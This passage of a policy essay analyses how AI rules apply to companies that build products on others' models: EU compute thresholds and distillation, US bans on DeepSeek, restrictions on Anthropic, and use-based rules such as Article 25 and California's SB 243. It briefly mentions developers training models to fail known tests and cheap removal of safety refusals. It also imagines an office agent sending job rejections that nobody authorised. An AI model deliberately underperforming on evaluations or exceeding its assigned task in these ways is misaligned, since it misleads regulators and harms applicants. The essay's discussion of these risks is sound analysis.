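A wrapper company then trains a student from scratch. The student has 50 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens, of which the teacher wrote 500 billion:

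6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The company keeps the teacher's text private and discarded half of it, so the teacher wrote a trillion tokens altogether. At two operations per parameter for each token, that took:

2 × (2 × 10^12) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's total is 8.5 × 10^24. That is below 10^25 and less than a hundredth of the compute that went into the teacher.

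Small changes in how the company works could alter the result. If it kept only a quarter of the teacher's text, the teacher would have generated 2 trillion tokens, and the total would rise to 1.25 × 10^25. If the company then published all that text, the total would fall back to 4.5 × 10^24. The Commission's rule therefore gives the company a reason to put the text online, where others can train on it too. If the company bought the text through an API, it might not know how many parameters the teacher has, and would have to estimate the number and document its assumptions.

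The financial saving is also large. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, estimate that renting chips for 10^25 operations costs about $7 million. At that price, the student's own training would cost around $3 million and the teacher's nearly $700 million.

On Pistillo and Villalobos's most generous estimate, a student trained with 4.5 × 10^24 operations would match an ordinary model trained with 4.5 × 10^25. It would perform like a model above the EU's threshold, but still far below its teacher's level.

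Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the AI Act could still cover such a student because of its capabilities. But a student that trails its teacher may not match the most advanced models. Its provider also has to notify the Commission only if the model crosses a compute threshold, so the Commission would otherwise have to find the model itself.

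Distillation may help wrappers avoid a compute threshold more than it helps upstream developers. The Commission treats a provider's later versions of its own model as the same model, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it harder to tell a new version from a new model. A developer that distils its own systemic-risk model may therefore have only another version of it, with the same duties. But a separate company that trains a new model on the original's outputs starts a new compute count.

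### The case against compute as a proxy for risk

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are likely to fail, partly because they leave some gains uncounted. She also disputes that more compute reliably makes a model more capable. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

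These examples are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they look, because they compare parameters, not compute, and a small model can take a lot of compute to train. One of the Commission's own examples, a model with 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, more than another with 3.8 billion parameters, because its developer used eleven times as much text. Still, the leaderboard shows that developers have learned to get much better performance from small models.

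Her other objections don't depend on that comparison. Two models with the same training compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Companies can also design models to avoid a threshold. The Biden order set a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data, so a developer could have avoided it by keeping such data just under half of the total.

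Dean Ball, who later wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* with Ramakrishnan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a compute threshold gives AI companies another reason to use less compute. They already want to do so because compute is a cost. He contrasts this with American bank regulation, which is based partly on size. It distorts banks' incentives, but banks generally still want to grow.

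Ball sees problems with both raising the threshold and leaving it fixed. If regulators keep raising it to follow the most advanced models, the rule covers only a few large companies that already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If regulators leave it fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) supports the second concern, with a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Ball would keep reporting requirements for frontier models but otherwise prefers to adapt existing law and develop voluntary testing standards.

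### The reply: a first filter, then tests

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, because compute is only loosely linked to ability, and ability to risk. They therefore want the threshold to serve only as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine most of the safety measures required. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant leads to a fuller risk assessment but doesn't determine the response.

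*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Heim and two other researchers, reaches the same view and explains why regulators can't simply start with the tests. Results vary with the wording of a question, evaluators have no standard method, and a test can't easily prove that an ability is absent. Developers can also train a model to do badly on a known test.

This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds cover harmless models. A developer whose large model turns out to be safe loses some time and money but needn't adopt precautions meant for a dangerous one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about registration, where a mistake results in some unnecessary paperwork. The answer also deals with Hooker's point about safety training, since the tests would distinguish between her two models.

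Using the threshold as a filter does not answer the complaint that dangerous products fall below it, because nobody has to test a model below the threshold. Defenders of compute thresholds have some partial replies. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer can't simply use less compute without making its model less capable, and that better algorithms are ordinary progress, not evasion. They leave low-compute dangers partly to other laws. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first.

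That last argument is persuasive about where a dangerous ability first appears, and it fits the fact that leading models have risen to about 10^27 operations. It barely covers what happens a year or two later, when a wrapper can get the same ability from a distilled or well-equipped smaller model, although regulators would at least know what to look for by then.

For agents, how serious the objection is depends on the underlying model's training compute. If the model is above the threshold, its developer has to assess it anyway, and Heim and Koessler say that a thorough assessment should include fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out its full capabilities. The threshold fails as a filter when the base model is below it but the wrapper's additions make the agent as capable as a model above it.

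Part of their case is out of date. They recommend counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14% in the cases they knew. Cursor says that at least three-quarters of the compute for its recent Composer models went into its own later training. A threshold that excluded this training would miss most of the compute, so the EU and the states were right to count it.

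Hooker's alternative is a threshold that moves each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, combined with an index of several performance measures. The moving threshold would address Ball's concern about covering the whole industry, but it would make the wrapper problem worse, because a distilled copy of last year's best model would fall further below the threshold each year. An index could catch that copy, but it would require testing many more models. Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to cover any distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold would need far fewer tests, but regulators could apply it only if they knew which model was the teacher.

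## Rules based on a model's origin

Some American restrictions depend on who developed the model inside a product, regardless of training compute. Being small or training very little doesn't help a wrapper company avoid them. It can instead switch to another developer's model, hide where its model came from, or argue that it has changed the model enough to make it a new one. The clearest example of such a restriction is a federal order against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model.

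### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order on July 24, 2026, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made it public on October 19, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government keep risky technology out of federal purchasing and computer systems. The order binds civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department.

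Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an article from the law firm Wiley, quotes two requirements for agencies. They must exclude "DeepSeek, DeepSeek-affiliated entities, and their products" from procurement and remove those products from their systems. The removal clause also requires them to remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which the procurement clause doesn't mention.

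Press accounts differ on whether agencies may still buy such products. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, describes the purchase ban as covering them, while International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) separates the purchase ban from the removal requirement. The quoted text fits the second account better, but the difference hardly matters in practice because an agency that bought a chatbot built on DeepSeek would have to remove it as soon as it was installed.

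The removal duty therefore covers the main forms of repackaging. A copy of R1 on an American company's servers is still a model that DeepSeek developed. A fine-tuned version and an agent that contains the model are both third-party products developed using DeepSeek. The quoted clauses do not exempt a product because its servers are in Virginia or because its maker trained the model extensively.

The wording may cover products that contain no DeepSeek model. Suppose programmers at a payroll software company use a coding assistant that runs on DeepSeek. Their finished program contains no AI, but they developed it using DeepSeek. DHS probably didn't intend to cover payroll software, since its stated reasons concern data leaks and flaws in the models. A model trained on DeepSeek's answers is a more plausible target, because it may have acquired some of DeepSeek's behavior.

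The order also affects wrapper companies that never deal with the government directly. Under standard clauses in many federal contracts, a contractor must make a reasonable inquiry into whether it has supplied DeepSeek-based products to a civilian agency or used them in its work for one. The inquiry covers subcontractors' products, and the contractor must report anything it finds within three business days. A wrapper company several steps down the supply chain can therefore expect its customers to ask which model it uses.

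The order has two large limits. First, it doesn't stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes. Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems* names Snowflake, Vercel and OpenRouter among the American companies that offer DeepSeek's models. Second, the order names no other Chinese developer, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that models from Moonshot and Alibaba also worry national security officials. A vendor could comply in full by replacing DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi, but if the danger comes from Chinese law and Chinese training, much of it would remain.

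### Narrower rules for soldiers and spies

The Department of War (the Pentagon) and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the civilian order is broader than theirs because it includes products developed using DeepSeek implementations. This is odd, since military and intelligence systems presumably hold more sensitive data.

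Congress has set some rules based on a model's origin. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026) reports that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 created an existing Pentagon ban covering DeepSeek and High-Flyer AI, which shares its name with the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. A ban on named developers should cover an unmodified copy of their model wherever it runs. It is a weaker basis for banning a model that someone else has retrained, unless the definition mentions derivatives.

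Congress also restricted DeepSeek on intelligence systems in late 2025, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. A provision summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, bars "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service" from intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run. Of all these restrictions, this one seems the easiest for a wrapper company to fall outside. "The DeepSeek application" most naturally means DeepSeek's own chat app, and "successor" suggests the next version from the same company, so neither term obviously covers an American company's agent that runs on DeepSeek's weights.

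### What changes when an American company hosts the model

Most of DHS's reasons for the order concern DeepSeek's own service. The company's servers are in China, where the law gives the government extensive access to private companies' systems. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* quotes a passage in which DHS links "DeepSeek-hosted instances" of the models to the collection of personal information and possible tracking of users. DHS also worries that officials' prompts will end up in China.

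An American company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers removes these dangers, as long as the software around the model doesn't send data abroad. A customer can check that by monitoring network traffic.

A model's weights retain what it learned in training. DHS warned that DeepSeek's models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, and that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". But its example of such security problems was a set of flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is poor evidence about the weights because an American host can run them without the app. As Freedom Bunker points out, the order doesn't include the evidence behind it.

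Two House committees made a more specific case about learned behaviour in a letter to Airbnb in April 2026. They cited an earlier congressional finding that Chinese state-backed models "covertly censor and manipulate information pursuant to Chinese law" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A travel company's assistant built on such a model could give a slanted answer about Taiwan even if it ran entirely on American servers.

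Fine-tuning can probably remove some of this. Researchers have cheaply undone models' safety refusals, and political refusals may be no harder to undo. But a company can only train away behaviour it has found. If a model wrote insecure code only for certain rare requests, ordinary testing could easily miss it, and a wrapper company might pass the fault on without knowing.

A ban that applies regardless of how a model is hosted is still defensible for federal agencies, because they hold sensitive data and can buy other models. The argument is weaker for a company that wants a cheap model to sort its customers' refund requests.

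### The House investigation

That letter to Airbnb was part of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, announced the investigation on April 29. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax among the developers of concern.

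The chairmen first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They asked which Chinese models each company used, why it had chosen them and what it had said to the models' developers (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026). In July they sent a similar letter to DoorDash (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). By then the committees were also examining where the models came from, whether their developers had distilled American systems without permission, and how companies were repackaging the models.

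The chairmen published their report on November 20. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* gives the main findings about the companies:

- Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in its customer support.
- DoorDash has authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models.
- Anysphere built its main coding model on a base model from Moonshot.

These facts came at least partly from the companies, which had been in discussions with the committees for months. The report found that Chinese models were widespread in the American economy but hard to track. Companies chose them because they were cheap, could be freely customised and performed nearly as well as the best models available. The report acknowledged that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance.

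Cursor told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. An obvious alternative is the Grok models developed by SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August. Political pressure may have changed a wrapper company's plans before any rule required it to change them. Switching would cost more for a startup not owned by a model developer.

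The report makes 12 recommendations. Under them, Congress or the agencies would ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, extend existing restrictions beyond DeepSeek, and remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Federal cybersecurity grants could not pay for the models. The chairmen also want a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training.

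The ban on use in contract work would affect tools as well as finished products. If a contractor's programmers used Composer 2 to write software for the Department of Agriculture, they would be using a model built on a Chinese one to perform a federal contract, even if they delivered only ordinary code.

Tom Uren, writing in Lawfare, criticised the report's account of the risks as vague. That seems fair for at least one of the report's warnings, that Chinese models may acquire functions which conventional security evaluations miss. A buyer can't test for a danger described that vaguely, and any developer's model could acquire such functions. The chairmen were more measured in their letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee released. They acknowledged companies' practical reasons for using Chinese models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and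 high-risk applications".

#### An AI bill of materials

The report also proposes an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components inside an AI product. Software suppliers already give some customers a similar list of the code libraries in a program. An AI bill of materials addresses the weakest point of rules based on origin, which is that they can't work if nobody knows what a product contains. Anysphere, for instance, did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2.

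To be useful here, the list would have to include each model's ancestors. A federal buyer who saw only "Composer 2, by Cursor" would not learn of Moonshot's involvement. The list would also have to cover products that switch between models, since a router might send one request to an OpenAI model and the next to a DeepSeek model.

A related proposal in Congress, Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would change the Pentagon's purchasing rules to restrict new, renewed and extended contracts, under the title "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". A bill of materials would help honest suppliers most, because they often don't know what their own suppliers use. A dishonest supplier could leave the Chinese model out, but it would then have made a false written statement to a customer, which is easier to punish than saying nothing.

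### When does a modified model stop being Chinese?

The chairmen's phrase "PRC-developed AI models" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China) is simple to apply to a model straight from Moonshot, but it is less clear how it applies to one that an American company has retrained. The table applies the different wordings to three versions of a Chinese open-weight model. For the existing rules, the original model is DeepSeek's.

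| Wording | Unmodified copy on American servers | Lightly fine-tuned in the United States | Most of the compute added in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS removal duty: "developed using DeepSeek implementations" | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| DHS purchase ban: DeepSeek "and their products" | Probably covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| Intelligence provision: "the DeepSeek application" | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
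| House proposal: "PRC-developed AI models" | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear |

An unmodified copy of a model is easy to classify by origin, because moving a file to another country doesn't change who made it. Light fine-tuning shouldn't change its origin either, since nearly everything the model can do still comes from the original developer.

The tests for origin give different results in the last column. Composer 2 is a real example, since about three-quarters of its compute came from Cursor's own training. It is Chinese under an ancestry test, because it started from Chinese weights, but American under a majority test. The European Commission's one-third test would probably make Cursor responsible for the model, but that test allocates duties and wasn't designed to determine nationality.

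A majority test would be cheap to evade. At the chip rental prices Heim and Koessler estimate, an American company could match the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 for around $4 million. It could train the model on more text until it had supplied more than half of the total training compute, without having to improve the model or remove anything that worried the government.

Customs officials have long faced a similar problem. Under American trade law, they generally have to decide whether a manufacturer has substantially transformed imported parts into a new article with a different name, character or use. Such a test for AI would depend on what the retraining achieved rather than how much compute it took, so useless training wouldn't count. But someone would have to decide whether a general assistant turned into a coding model has a new character, and companies would learn the answer only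 after paying for the training.

South Korea seems to have applied a strict ancestry test. According to the National Law Review, it dropped the internet company Naver from its national model programme for relying on pre-trained components that were not independent. The strictness suited the programme's purpose, which was to build up a domestic industry. The same article argues that any national model built on an American or Chinese base "inherits the underlying ecosystem's legal exposure". That argument would apply to much of the world's AI. Alibaba's Qwen models alone are the base of about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face.

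American export law also contains a test based on hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights of advanced closed models trained anywhere in the world in facilities built around American chips. A closed model that a Chinese company trained on Nvidia chips could therefore fall under American export controls. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but as of July 2026 it had not formally removed the text.

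The best test depends on the danger. If the concern is data sent to China, lawmakers should ask where the model runs and who can see the traffic, and its ancestry is irrelevant. If the concern is hidden or slanted behaviour, an ancestry test is the cautious choice, because nobody can yet show that retraining has removed everything harmful. The test should allow exemptions, for example after a review of the modified model, or companies will have no reason to try to remove harmful behaviour. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would have created a registry of AI systems from foreign adversaries and a similar procedure for taking systems off it, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*.

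The House chairmen also worry about dependence on China. Assessing that dependence requires asking a different question, whether the American company could continue without its Chinese supplier. Cursor can keep running Composer 2 whatever Moonshot does, because it has the weights. But if it needs a new Chinese base model for each new version, it remains dependent no matter how much training it adds.

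### Two restrictions on an American developer

The federal government has also restricted models from Anthropic, an American company, in two quite different ways, which affected wrapper companies differently.

#### The export-control letters

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic needed an export licence to make either model available to any foreign person anywhere in the world, and had to suspend access. A second letter on June 26 exempted some "trusted partners". Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in July.

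The department never published the letters, so it is not publicly known whether they legally covered third-party products. In practice, they affected many such products. A company in Paris that had built an agent on Fable 5 lost the model when Anthropic cut off access. Renaming or scaffolding could not have helped, because every request still went through Anthropic's API.

An American wrapper company with customers in Paris faced a harder legal question, because those customers received Fable 5's answers through its product but never used the model directly. If that counted as making the model available to a foreign person, the company needed a licence or had to block those customers. The purpose of the controls supports this broad reading, since a foreign user could otherwise reach the model through any American reseller. A cautious company would have moved its foreign customers to an older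 model until the matter was clear.

This kind of restriction works only on closed models, because nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded.

#### The Pentagon's designation

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk covered third-party products much more explicitly, but only in work for the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had first announced a far wider restriction, writing on February 27 that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Read literally, that would have barred an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to draft its marketing.

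The legal measures that followed in March were narrower. The Pentagon used two statutes, including the 2018 act that DHS later used against DeepSeek. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the designation under that act covers software and services with embedded information technology and extends to every subcontractor, but applies only to Pentagon procurement. Mondaq's *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues* reports that the government also confirmed it would not terminate contractors for using Anthropic's products in other work.

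Suppose a small company sells a maintenance-scheduling tool that runs on Claude. It can't supply the tool for a covered Pentagon contract, even under its own brand or through a larger contractor. It can still sell the same tool to an airline.

The courts split over the designation. A federal court in California blocked the measure taken under the other statute in March, and in August found it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act, two to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

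Contractors have received demands that go beyond the law. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes questionnaires about whether any product is "powered by or integrated with Anthropic technology", whether suppliers further down the chain use it, and whether the contractor plans to adopt it later. Some large contractors wrote their own forms and asked subcontractors to certify, after a comprehensive audit of their internal systems, that they had no Anthropic products. Some requests came under contracts that didn't contain the relevant clause.

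Many of the forms cite the federal law against false statements, so a careless answer can be a criminal matter. A subcontractor may find it easier to stop using Claude entirely than to prove which of its tools are used for Pentagon work. A wrapper company could therefore lose civilian customers over a restriction that legally applies only to military contracts.

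## Rules based on what a system does

From December 2027, a tool that ranks job applicants in the EU will need the same risk management, documentation and human oversight whether it runs on Claude, DeepSeek or a model the seller trained. The tool's purpose triggers the rule, so the seller can't avoid it by switching suppliers, staying small or not training a model. The seller would have to change what the product does or persuade a regulator that it does something else.

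### Article 25 and the high-risk system

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two situations. In the first, the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. In the second, the system's intended purpose appears on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements.

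A company that builds a recruiting system on someone else's model is that system's provider in the ordinary way. Article 25 deals with companies that start from a finished system. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, business user or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

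- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

None of these depends on training compute. A staffing agency that buys an applicant-ranking system and sells it under a new logo becomes its provider, even if it doesn't change the software. The agency can agree by contract that the original company keeps the provider's duties, but Article 25 mentions such contracts only for renaming.

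A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical retailer whose system was assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to judge current employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyzes applicants' videos. Schnurr considers those changes probably substantial but is less sure about smaller ones, such as using the system for every advertised job, retraining it on the past year's applications or lowering the cut-off for the shortlist.

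In another of his variants, which matters more to wrapper companies, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether the vendor needs a new conformity assessment depends largely on whether the original one anticipated the swap. A wrapper company that expects to change models every few months therefore has a reason to plan for those changes in its first assessment, even though that makes the assessment harder.

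### A recruiting tool built on a chatbot

In Schnurr's clearest example of a changed purpose, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and connects its own tool to it through an API. The tool sends a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Although the company has trained no model and has not altered the chat system, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a purpose on the high-risk list. Under the rules for models, the same company would count as a mere interface and have no duties.

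The chat system may already be high-risk before the recruiting company adapts it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The rule about changing a purpose would then not apply, since it covers only systems not yet classified as high-risk. The recruiting company would probably still be the provider because it sells the tool under its own name, but it could try to negotiate a contract that leaves the duties with the chat system's provider.

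### Staff who compare candidates and agents that drift into hiring

Schnurr then considers a harder case, in which an employer licenses the same chat system as a general assistant for all its staff. The personnel department still ranks candidates by hand, but people there use the assistant to summarize CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether the employer has changed the system's purpose. He has the same doubt about university teachers who use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions and then grade the answers themselves.

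He warns that a low bar would turn many ordinary business users into providers of high-risk systems. CERRE's paper series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high bar. The concern is still reasonable, because an employer with 500 office staff can't easily know what each of them asks a chatbot.

The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, and the draft guidelines partly clarify which ones. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), pointing a person to relevant data could be preparatory under the draft, but a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role and is not exempt. On that basis, a summary of one CV is probably exempt, a table that scores six candidates is probably not, and a table that only lists their degrees falls somewhere between. The exemption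 also does not cover profiling, which means evaluating personal aspects of someone, and a comparison of candidates can easily become profiling.

It seems fairest to look at what the employer decided. If the employer tells recruiters to compare candidates with the assistant, or knows that they routinely do and lets them continue, it has given the system a new purpose. One recruiter doing this once on their own initiative should not count as a new purpose.

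An agent may take on a new purpose without any human deciding that it should. Suppose a manager asks an office agent to clear an inbox, and the agent sends rejections to job applicants it judges to be weak, though nobody chose to use it for hiring. Schnurr considers the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to a system whose real purpose emerges from its own behavior, and he asks the Commission for guidance.

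If the agent's provider advertised it for every kind of office work, the draft guidelines would probably make that provider responsible. If the provider had clearly excluded hiring, the employer is the better candidate, because it decided which inbox the agent could open and could have stopped the agent from sending rejections. But it is a stretch to say that giving an agent access to an inbox modifies the agent's intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle whether it does.

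### When the high-risk duties begin

Schnurr's recruiting company does not have these duties yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems with a listed purpose, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for those connected with regulated products. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act.

According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A company that launches a recruiting tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without a conformity assessment.

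Wrapper companies may find this exemption hard to keep. Upstream developers regularly retire models, and a wrapper that uses an API must then move to a new one. The amendments do not specify whether a new model inside an otherwise unchanged product counts as a significant change of design. If it does, a wrapper company could lose its exemption when its supplier retires a model.

Some duties based on use already apply. Since August 2, 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and businesses that publish deepfakes have had to label them. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a business can have the labeling duty without any technical control over the AI system. A brand that only hires an advertising agency does not have this duty, but one that chooses the agency's AI tools or directs their use probably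 does.

### Three other ways to write a use-based rule

#### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the European Parliament added the ban during negotiations on the Commission's proposal, which had not included it.

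The ban covers a provider in two cases. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. This includes a company that downloads an open-weight image model and sells it as an "undressing" app, whoever trained the model. The second is when the system has a different intended purpose, but people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

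The second case matters for ordinary wrappers. A company that sells a photo editor built on another developer's image model has to take its own precautions. It can't defend itself by showing that it never advertised nudity, or that the developer should have trained the model better. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives examples of precautions, including cleaner training data, refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, detection of abuse and a way for people to report images. The company can't retrain a closed model, but it can take most of the other precautions.

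It is less clear how the ban applies to a developer that publishes only a model's weights. The ban covers AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models on their own. But the preamble mentions open-source releases and lists measures that only a model's trainer can take, so legislators seem to have expected the ban to cover some of these developers.

Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A nudification company with €2 million in turnover therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000, so an order to withdraw the app may deter it more.

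#### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so the law doesn't cover the shop's chatbot for orders and returns.

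SB 243's duties apply to the operator, meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A startup that sells an "AI friend" built on another company's API is therefore the operator. The model's developer has no duties for that product, though it may be an operator if its own chatbot fits the definition.

An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled
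- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

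A user injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A wrapper company can comply by using filters, notices and instructions to the model, and needs to know little about how someone else trained it.

SB 243 applies based on what a chatbot can do, whereas the EU's high-risk rules depend mainly on what the provider intends. An operator can't avoid SB 243 by calling its AI friend a "journaling aid" if the product still sustains relationships with its users. A disadvantage of this definition is that it may also cover a friendly general assistant with a good memory, even if its seller never thought of it as a companion.

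#### China's registration of applications

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The definition of a provider expressly includes companies that offer their service through an API. The rules do not cover companies that use the technology only internally. Providers are responsible for what their services generate, as if they had produced the content themselves.

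In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and complete a filing with the authorities before launch. In practice, this works as an approval. But an application that directly calls a model whose developer has already completed the filing can use a simpler registration with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. By the end of 2024, the administration had recorded 302 filings, and local offices had registered 105 such applications. Companies must also display the name and the filing or registration number of the service they use.

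A Shanghai company that builds a travel assistant on an approved Alibaba model registers locally and shows the model's number. If it fine-tunes the model first, it probably needs a full filing, because it is no longer simply calling an approved model. It can't openly build a public service on a model that nobody has filed. A 2024 technical standard directed providers who rely on another company's base model to choose one that had completed the filing process.

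This arrangement spares small companies from repeating tests on a model they did not train. The disclosure rule would have prevented the confusion over Composer 2's origins. But China's approval process is also a tool of censorship, because services must uphold "core socialist values". Another country could copy the simpler registration and the public model number without the political tests, although it would still need an authority to approve the base models.

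| Rule | What triggers it | Who has the duties | What the upstream developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | The system's intended purpose | The system's provider, including a wrapper that changes the purpose | Supplies information, with exceptions |
| EU nudification ban | The purpose, or a foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | The provider, and anyone who uses a system to make the material | Complies if it offers a system itself |
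| California's SB 243 | A chatbot's capacity to act as a companion | Whoever offers the platform to Californians | Nothing, unless it runs such a platform |
| China's measures | Offering generative AI to the public | The service's provider | Completes a filing on which applications can rely |

### The case for regulating uses

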